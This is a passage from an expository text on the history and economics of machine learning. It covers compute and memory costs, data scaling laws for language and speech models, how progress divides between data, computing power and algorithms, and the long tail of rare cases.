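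Storage was a much smaller obstacle than computing power. At the size AlexNet used, the 1.2 million images take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed. Disks to hold them would have cost around $1.9 million in 1990 but between $2,400 and $12,000 in 2000. Hwang argues that neural networks would have failed without enough computing power even if the data had been available earlier. The arithmetic supports this for any ordinary laboratory before about 2005, but it can't show how much of AlexNet's success was due to hardware, because AlexNet also used new training methods.

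### Cheap operations, expensive models

Researchers used cheaper computing power to train larger models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet. That works out to almost fivefold growth a year on average over 13 years. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which covers a wider set of notable models, similarly found that training compute was doubling about every five months.

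These are outside estimates, since the largest American developers rarely publish the numbers. Growth is also uneven, and Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Chinese models with published designs are smaller. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula $C=6ND$ therefore gives about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, six million times AlexNet's total.

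Chips have not become cheaper nearly fast enough to offset the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, performance per average dollar of AI chip spending has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. If training compute grows fivefold a year while each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, the cost of training more than triples each year.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, or roughly a dollar per quintillion ($10^{18}$) operations. At that rate, training AlexNet would cost less than 50 cents.

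Total chip sales followed the same pattern. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $3.8 billion spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold, mostly because buyers spent more. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price of the chips, not electricity, cooling or buildings. According to USC's *DRAM Deficit*, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from an estimated $360 billion in 2025.

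Although a single operation is now cheap, building a leading model costs more than almost any university could pay. A student can repeat AlexNet for little money, but a few companies control the most advanced experiments, much as the government controlled the ASCI Red supercomputer.

Even the price per unit of memory has recently stopped falling. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory also became scarce as factories switched to supplying data centres. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that 64-gigabyte kits had gone from $240 to about $1,350. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from the main type of memory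 rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

By August 2026 a gigabyte of memory cost about what it had in 2007 (TechSpot, 2026). Hard drives had also more than doubled in price in a year (Niall, 2026, *Niall’s virtual diary archives*). The chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year for shortages and demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. A memory maker gains if buyers believe this and order early, but prices have already risen. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs a terabyte just to store its parameters. A terabyte of ordinary memory cost about $3,800 in September 2025 and about $21,000 a year later.

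## How much improvement does more data buy?

With memory and disks getting more expensive, a company that wants a bigger corpus needs an idea of how much the extra text would help. In nearly every published experiment, errors keep falling as data grows, but each further halving of the error takes many times more data. Estimates of that multiple for language models range from about 7 to about 1,500, mostly because researchers have measured the error in different ways.

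### Then or than

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) describes an experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research, who were trying to build a better grammar checker. Before spending money on designing new learning methods or giving the old ones better clues, they trained existing methods on far more text.

The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program gets a sentence with the word blanked out and uses the surrounding words to choose the right one. The training labels cost nothing, because the printed word in well-edited newspaper text is almost always correct. Labels for other language tasks can be very expensive. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word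 in a billion-word corpus would take people 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour.

Earlier work on confusable words had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which they had kept out of the training text.

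They compared four learners. Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word or phrase goes with each answer, then combines the probabilities as if the clues were independent. Like the digit reader, the perceptron adjusts its weights after each mistake by adding and subtracting. Winnow does the same by multiplying. The fourth, a memory-based learner, uses only the words just before and after the blank, and picks the answer that occurred most often between them in training. If it has no record of the pair, it uses one neighbour alone.

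Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words was still rising at a billion words of text. For "then" and "than", it rose from 96.2 percent with a million words to 98.8 percent with a billion, which cut errors by about two-thirds. "Among" and "between" were harder to tell apart. Accuracy rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent over the same range, which cut errors by slightly less than half.

More data also changed the ranking of the methods. In the companion paper's test of five learners, the memory-based one was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who compared methods on the usual million words could therefore easily have picked the wrong one. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best learner trained on one million.

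Banko and Brill also tried to benefit from a large corpus without correct labels. They trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, had them label the rest, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy reached 97.2 percent with 100 million extra words. With 500 million it fell to 95.9 percent, slightly below its starting level, because the classifiers' mistakes had begun to outweigh the benefit of more text.

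Finally, they looked at the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had never come up in training, so more text might fix them. In 42 percent, the nearby words did not show which word was correct. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, a program that uses only nearby words cannot tell "it's" from "its", however much text it has counted.

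### The case for simple methods and a lot of data

The best-known argument for data is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), in which the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira held that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their main examples were speech recognition and translation, where the best systems of the time relied on huge tables of memorised phrases. They also described a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the gap with pixels from other photographs. It did badly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions.

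"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" distinguishes tasks that already have many examples to learn from and tasks that don't. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day, so examples of that work exist in bulk. People rarely mark up the grammar of sentences except for research, so there is no comparable supply of examples for training a program to do it.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it compares a simple method trained on a lot of data with an elaborate one trained on little, which doesn't show which is better when both have a lot. When Banko and Brill compared methods that all had a lot of data, the simplest came last. Second, Halevy and colleagues suggested that for many tasks about a billion examples cover nearly everything that matters, but after a billion words, more than half of winnow's remaining errors involved words that were not in its training data.

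### Why simple methods lead early and then stall

A method's error has two parts. One comes from having too few examples to set the parameters well, and it shrinks as data grows. The other comes from patterns the method cannot represent, and more data does not reduce it. A simple method has few parameters to estimate, so the first part is small even with little data, but the second is large.

Suppose that with $n$ thousand examples a simple method gets $10 + 10/\sqrt{n}$ percent of cases wrong, and a flexible one gets $2 + 40/\sqrt{n}$ percent wrong. With 1,000 examples, the simple method gets 20 percent wrong and the flexible one 42 percent. Their error rates are equal at about 14,000 examples. With 100,000, the simple method's error rate is 11 percent and can't fall below 10, while the flexible one's is 6 percent and can still fall toward 2.

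The memory-based learner fits this pattern. It can learn quickly from two neighbouring words, but those words often lack the information needed to get the answer right.

### The power law

Researchers usually describe the shrinking part of the error with a power law. If $D$ is the amount of training data, then

$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-a}.$$

$E$ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. $B D^{-a}$ is the excess error above the floor, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it falls. To find how much more data halves the excess, multiply $D$ by some factor $k$ and require

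$$B\,(kD)^{-a} = \tfrac12\,B\,D^{-a}.$$

Everything except $k$ cancels, which leaves $k^{-a} = \tfrac12$, or

$$k = 2^{1/a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the value in many textbook problems, halving the excess takes 4 times the data. With $a = 0.25$ it takes 16 times, and with $a = 0.1$ it takes 1,024 times. Small exponents are common in problems where many cases are rare.

If the floor is zero, Banko and Brill's figures imply an exponent of about 0.16 for "then" and "than", so halving the errors takes about 70 times the text. For "among" and "between", the exponent is about 0.09, and halving the errors takes about 2,300 times the text. Both estimates are rough because each comes from only two data points.

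### Two scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as data, parameters or training compute grow. For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3.

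Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this at OpenAI. They trained one large network on subsets of a web corpus, from about 22 million tokens up to 23 billion, and stopped each run when the loss on separate test text stopped falling. Their fit was

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}.$$

With an exponent of 0.095, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data ($2^{1/0.095}$). The result is sensitive to the exponent. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted data and model size together, they got 0.103, which lowers the factor to about 840.

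Two years later a DeepMind team trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the floor, which represents how unpredictable text is even to a perfect predictor. The second is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of too little data. Halving the third term takes $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12 times the data.

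The floor accounts for most of the gap between 1,500 and 12. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so 1,500 is the factor for halving the whole loss, while Hoffmann's 12 is for halving only the part that more data can remove. The table shows what Hoffmann's formula predicts, using the unrounded values and leaving out the extra loss from using a small model.

| Training tokens | Excess from limited data | Predicted loss | Drop in loss from the row above |
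|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.12 | 2.81 | – |
| 10 billion | 0.58 | 2.27 | 19% |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 2.00 | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 7% |

The excess falls by 48 percent in every row, but the loss falls by less each time because the floor makes up more of it. Fitting a power law without a floor to the first two rows would give an exponent of 0.092, almost the same as Kaplan's. Over the whole range that Kaplan's group covered, the average exponent is about 0.12. Fitting a formula without a floor to data that has one should therefore give a small exponent.

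Kaplan's group knew that the loss had to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it in their runs. At 34 trillion tokens, roughly the amount DeepSeek used in 2026, their formula predicts a loss of about 1.05, far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, so their losses are not exactly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that Kaplan's formula fails well before 34 trillion tokens.

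The two groups also counted data differently. Kaplan's $D$ is the amount of distinct text, which the model could go through several times, while Hoffmann's is the number of tokens processed, most of them only once.

Twelve times DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be about 400 trillion, more than the central estimate of the effective stock of public text, which is 300 trillion.

### How to divide a training budget

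The two laws also lead to different choices about how to use more compute. Under Kaplan's law, the best use of ten times as much training compute is a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

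*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists several explanations for the disagreement, including how each group counted parameters and computation and how it tuned the training of models of different sizes. It also found that Chinchilla's advice held up under changes to the method.

Hoffmann's exponent for data has held up less well. To check the fit without the original data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The original paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A better fit gave a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.366.

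| Fit | Floor | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 | about 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.366 | about 7 times |

With the better fit, it takes less data to halve the excess, but there is also less excess to remove. For a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens, the last two formulas in the table both predict a loss of about 2.0. At 10 trillion tokens, the second formula predicts 1.77, which no amount of data could reach under the third formula because it is below that formula's floor.

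### Do the scaling laws still hold?

Scaling laws work well within the range of sizes researchers have tested, but companies mostly want them for predicting the next, much larger model. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how far such forecasts can be trusted. They fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs with the standard procedure, then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 14-fold to 146-fold.

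Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, leaving errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. But a better search does not always solve the problem. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Theory is little help in choosing between them because nobody has yet explained why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

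This is a problem for forecasts, but it is not evidence that pretraining (the first stage of training, on existing text) has stopped working. Hoffmann's formula predicts smaller and smaller drops in loss, so slower progress on that measure is consistent with the formula.

These laws do not carry over directly to training by trial and error, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the ones it gets right. The model generates most of that text itself, and a thousand attempts at one problem are less useful than attempts at a thousand different ones, so $D$ has no obvious counterpart. The floor is different too, because a maths problem can have one checkable answer, whereas the next word of an essay is partly unpredictable.

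### Moore's forecast for speech

In 2001 Roger Moore, of the British company 20/20 Speech, forecast how much data a speech recogniser would need to match a person. His paper, *There's No Data Like More Data*, used results from a French group that had trained a broadcast-news recogniser on up to 140 hours of speech. The share of words it got wrong fell in a straight line when he plotted it against the logarithm of the number of hours.

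He extended the line. With 10,000 hours the recogniser would still get 12 percent of words wrong, and an error rate near zero would need up to 10 million hours. These figures imply a fall of about four percentage points for every tenfold increase in data:

$$\text{error (percent)} \approx 28 - 4\log_{10}(\text{hours}).$$

For comparison, he estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and a 70-year-old about 100,000, so ten million hours is about a hundred lifetimes of listening. He concluded that more data alone was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed more structured models that made better use of existing data.

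The straight line was probably too optimistic for the methods of the time. It subtracts the same number of percentage points from the error rate for every tenfold increase in data, so it eventually falls below zero. A power law divides the error rate by the same factor each time. A power law that matches Moore's line at 10 and 100 hours would still leave 8 percent of words wrong at 10 million hours. With only 140 hours of data, nobody could have told the two curves apart.

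OpenAI's Whisper came much closer to the amounts Moore had in mind. The company trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with existing transcripts, many of them imperfect. At that amount Moore's line predicts an error rate of 4.7 percent. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) gives these results for English:

| Test | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 2.7% |
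| TED talks | 4.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 13.8% |
| Meetings recorded by a distant microphone | 36.4% |
| Average of 14 tests | 12.8% |

TED talks are probably the closest match to broadcast news, and Moore's line was about right for them. It was far too optimistic for telephone calls and meetings. On a separate set of 25 recordings, professional transcribers did only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper.

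The variety of the data mattered as well as the number of hours. An earlier neural network that learned to transcribe from audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0, matched Whisper on clean audiobooks but got an average of 29.3 percent of words wrong across the same 14 tests.

Whisper's results also suggest a steeper slope than Moore's. Across languages, the error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in training data, an exponent of 0.25. On Moore's line, cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 percent takes about 300 times the data. The comparison is loose because languages with more data also differ in other ways.

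Google passed Moore's 10 million hours in 2023, when Zhang, Han and colleagues described a model trained first on 12 million hours of untranscribed speech in more than 300 languages (*Google USM*). The model then matched or beat Whisper in many languages after training on only a seventh as much transcribed speech. Its error rate was still not close to zero. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) lists a version that got 6.5 percent of characters wrong on a test covering 102 languages. However, the 12 million hours averaged only about 40,000 per language.

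Moore was right that recognisers would need an enormous amount of speech and new methods. The neural networks introduced from about 2010 cut errors significantly, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a 2014 review. But Moore had hoped that better models would get more out of the data people already had, and he worried that the field was wasting it. Whisper was trained on almost 5,000 times as many hours of speech as the recogniser behind his forecast, and 68 times as many as he thought a ten-year-old had heard, although it also learned dozens of languages.

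## Was it data, computing power or better algorithms?

The usual explanation for machine learning's return is more data and cheaper computing. Official accounts often add better algorithms, meaning better network designs and training procedures. A 2016 White House report that Hwang quotes, for example, credits all three. Because all three improved over the same years, their rise alone can't show which of them mattered. A better test is to change one and hold the others fixed, which researchers have done directly for a small network from 1989 and, with more guesswork, for language models. Scale, meaning bigger networks trained on more data with more computing, gets the largest share of the credit. The split is rough, though, because some better algorithms help only at large scale.

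### Hinton's four causes

By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. In a 2015 lecture, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Geoffrey Hinton gave four reasons for its disappointing results. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting weights badly, and they had used the wrong non-linearity, the function a unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

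Bad starting weights and the wrong non-linearity both weaken the training signal. Backpropagation finds the slope for an early weight by multiplying together one factor for each later layer, roughly a connection's weight times the steepness of the unit's non-linearity. The usual non-linearity was the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose steepness never exceeds 1/4. With weights of about 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer, so after ten layers at most a millionth of it is left and the early layers barely learn. The modern replacement, the rectified linear unit, outputs $\max(0,x)$. Its steepness is 1 whenever $x$ is positive, so it doesn't shrink the signal. But if the weights start at 0.5, the signal still halves at every layer and falls to about a thousandth after ten layers.

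Hinton's numbers for data and computing are much looser. In a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he said that computers in the 1980s were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. By 2015 his figure for computing was a thousand times larger, probably because the best networks had become so much bigger. His figures compare the 1980s with whatever was working well when he gave them.

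Researchers in the 1990s had some good reasons to prefer other methods to neural networks. Support vector machines, which learn only one layer of weights, needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. In 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks worked. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. In Hinton's view, both were wrong because the obstacle had always been practical.

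One of Hinton's remedies shows how an algorithm can make up for a shortage of labelled data. His group first trained a network one layer at a time on unlabelled examples, which gave backpropagation sensible starting weights. In 2009 a network trained this way got 23.0 percent of speech sounds wrong on the TIMIT test, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier system. By 2015 Hinton thought the extra step was unnecessary for anyone with plenty of labelled data. Even this method needed scale. Yann LeCun told Communications of the ACM that it worked very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, which researchers had only recently obtained.

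### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network with about 9,760 parameters to read ZIP code digits. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, re-created it in 2022. Because the original images no longer existed, he shrank digits from MNIST to the original size of 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of images, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

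The original training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The speed did not make the network much more accurate. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper, and the substitute images could easily account for the difference.

Then he brought in modern methods one by one. With a newer way of measuring error, the network learned all its training images perfectly but misread 87 test digits, so it was memorising. A newer procedure for updating the weights cut the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel at random, so that the network rarely saw the same picture twice, cut them to 43. Finally he added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Together with a change to rectified linear units, this cut the errors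 to 32. Rectified units alone had made no substantial difference, probably because the signal hardly fades in a network this shallow.

He also tried a bigger training set of 50,000 images.

| Test digits misread, out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

How much credit data gets depends on whether it is added before or after the modern methods. Adding it first eliminates 28 errors, but adding it after them eliminates only 8. Most of the gain from the modern methods came from shifting images and dropout, which both help a network learn more from few examples, so extra data then helped less. Averaged over the two orders, data accounts for 18 of the 58 errors eliminated and the methods for 40. With so few errors, a difference of eight could be partly luck.

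Training on more data also took more computing. The run with 1989 methods and 50,000 images went through the images 100 times, processing about 30 times as many as the original run. It would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. The modern methods took less time, nearly four times as long as the original training, but researchers needed decades of experiments, mostly on faster computers, to find them. Karpathy expected further gains to need a larger network and therefore a bigger computer.

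### Counting better algorithms as saved computing

For larger systems, researchers usually convert an improved algorithm into the computing it saves. They fix a level of performance, find the training compute that the old and new methods each need to reach it, and divide:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones at once, while older designs read a text one token at a time. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the best older network for translating English into French had needed $7.7\times10^{19}$ operations to train. A transformer did at least as well with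 $3.3\times10^{18}$, about 23 times fewer. A larger transformer matched a combination of several older networks with about a fiftieth of the computing.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computing it took to train a network to match AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest. By 2019 it took 44 times less, because the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass. Over the same seven years, they estimated, hardware became 11 times more efficient. Together, the two gains made the same result roughly 480 times cheaper.

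The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30. But the method only counts gains made after somebody first reached the target, so it leaves out the advances that led to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown thought such first-time advances might add a further hundredfold gain or more.

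In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily with time. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that is about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so added computing power contributed more than better algorithms.

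They also divided the credit by averaging over every order in which the improvements could have come, as with Karpathy's digits. Scaling up models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the progress, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The algorithms' share shrank as budgets grew, from about 41 percent of the progress between a 2012 network and one from 2016 to 19 percent of the progress between the same 2012 network and OpenAI's GPT-3.

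Nobody in their data had achieved anything close to a 22,000-fold saving in practice. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho has since conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that his paper wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated yearly gain up to nine times smaller.

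### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by training small language models and removing the improvements of the past decade one at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because several fixed the same problems.

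The transformer was different. Compared with an LSTM, the leading older design, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, it needed about 8 times less computing to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Its advantage grows because its loss falls along a steeper power law. Suppose the old design's error above the floor is $C^{-0.08}$ and the new one's is $C^{-0.10}$, with compute $C$ in units of $10^{15}$ operations. To match the old design at $C$, the new one needs only $C^{0.8}$, so its gain is

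$$\frac{C}{C^{0.8}} = C^{0.2}.$$

At $10^{15}$ operations the gain is 1, meaning no advantage. At $10^{20}$ operations it is 10, although nobody has touched the algorithm in between.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the amount of computing typically used in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between model size and data. If they are right, the same ideas reduced the computing needed by companies with large computers a thousandfold, but that needed by a small laboratory perhaps tenfold. The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from LSTM experiments below about $10^{17}$ operations to $10^{22}$, a more than hundred-thousandfold increase. They also found almost no research on how to scale LSTMs well, so better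 tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models. Improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, while those meant for large models did worse than the baseline at the smallest scale and caught up with it as the models grew.

### Better algorithms or better text?

Some of what researchers have called algorithmic progress came from better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports it. They trained small models on every combination of seven publicly known training recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

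Patel and Han concluded that the gains from recipes and from text were mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a text effect explained 88 percent of the differences in test scores. The reductions in computing overlapped more than that suggests. If they were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but measured together, the 2025 recipe and text cut the computing needed about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

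The experiment used at most $10^{19}$ operations per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Large models may gain less from careful filtering, because they can also store mediocre text. Patel and Han also thought that better recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which can't be tested on small models. And "better text" mostly meant better selection from the same web archive. For the latest collection, the selection used a program trained to predict which pages would help, which is arguably an algorithm too.

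### Why the shares do not add up

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, and datasets 2.5-fold. Multiplying these rates or turning them into percentages would count some growth twice, because training compute depends partly on the number of training tokens ($C=6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens). If the figures describe the same models, larger datasets already account for about half of the fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale.

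Even without double counting, credit can't be divided into fixed shares when one factor changes the value of another. Suppose a system's ability is its data times its computing power, and both grow from 1 to 10. Ability rises from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. Data alone would have added 9, and so would computing power alone. The other 81 come from increasing both together, and any way of dividing them between the two factors is a convention.

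On Karpathy's small task the factors partly replaced each other. At the scale of language models they mostly reinforce each other:

- More computing raises the return on algorithms, as the transformer's growing advantage shows.
- Better algorithms raise the return on computing, by making large networks trainable at all.
- More data raises the return on both, because a big network with few examples memorises them.

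Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. An idea can also fail in small experiments and work in large ones, so a laboratory without large computers may discard it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats this need for computing power as a possible bottleneck on future progress. If research needs experiments as much as it needs clever researchers, more of one helps little when the other is scarce. The paper notes that algorithmic progress has so far depended on ever more computing power.

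### Did the hardware pick the winner?

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which took off only when graphics chips turned out to suit them. Hwang likewise calls the match between graphics chips and neural networks an unexpected historical convergence, and adds that more specialised chips run faster but handle fewer kinds of work. As chipmakers design for today's networks, ideas that need a different kind of arithmetic become harder to try.

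The transformer is a partial test of the hardware lottery. It suits graphics chips well because it handles all the tokens of a text at once. But Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage in operations rather than hours, so their result doesn't depend on how fast the design runs on a particular chip. The lottery could still explain how much attention a design gets. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs.

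A suitable chip alone was not enough, either. Bell Labs worked on special neural-network chips, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, but neural networks still had to wait for cheap graphics cards and large labelled datasets. Hooker's claim that better ideas lost is harder to check, because nobody has trained the losing methods at today's scale.

### Changing the goal

Historians point to what researchers were trying to do, which these measurements leave out. From 1972, according to a project summary from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, IBM's speech group turned speech recognition from a study of language and perception into a problem of statistical data processing. Xiaochang Li, whose work Haigh summarises, links this change to IBM's search for new uses for its mainframes, which faced competition from smaller computers. IBM sold computing power, so it had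 good reason to back a method that needed a lot of it.

The French sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières (2018) described the longer history as a dispute between researchers who wanted machines to reason with symbols and those who wanted them to adapt to examples. In their account, neural-network researchers used the new data and computing power to win back a field whose leaders had defined AI in a way that excluded them. They saw data and computing power as causes of the revival that had an effect because a group with different goals was ready to use them.

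ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s allows a rough comparison of approaches, because the statistical recogniser Dragon and the rule-based Harpy both came from Carnegie Mellon and probably ran on similar machines. If Jelinek was right that Dragon was better, the choice of approach already made a difference when neither system had more data or faster computers than the other.

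## Why do rare cases stay difficult as data grows?

More data and computing lower a system's average error, but common cases dominate that average. Learning systems face a long tail of many kinds of cases that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Even after Banko and Brill trained their word-choice program on a billion words, more than half of the errors they examined involved a helpful word that had never appeared in the training data.

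### How much of the world is in the tail?

Words in English roughly follow Zipf's law. The most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. More generally, the probability of the $k$th most common kind of case is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-\beta}}{1^{-\beta}+2^{-\beta}+3^{-\beta}+\dots}$$

The tail exponent $\beta$ is about 1 for words. When $\beta$ is smaller, the tail is heavier, meaning rare kinds make up a larger share of the total.

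If there are 50,000 kinds and $\beta$ is 1, the most common kind makes up about 9 percent of all examples. Each kind after the thousandth most common makes up less than one in 11,000 examples, but together those 49,000 kinds make up 34 percent.

A rare case on the road may be a combination of common things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes with a person, a pole and a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any large driving dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of each combination.

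### Cases that never turn up

If a case has probability $p$, a set of $n$ independent examples misses it completely with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

Koopman compares rare cases to the Powerball grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million. A million tickets have a 99.7 percent chance of containing no grand prize winner, and a program that learned from them would then have no example of the most important outcome. Even for a one-in-a-million case, there is a 37 percent chance that a million examples will not include it, and a 5 percent chance that three million will not.

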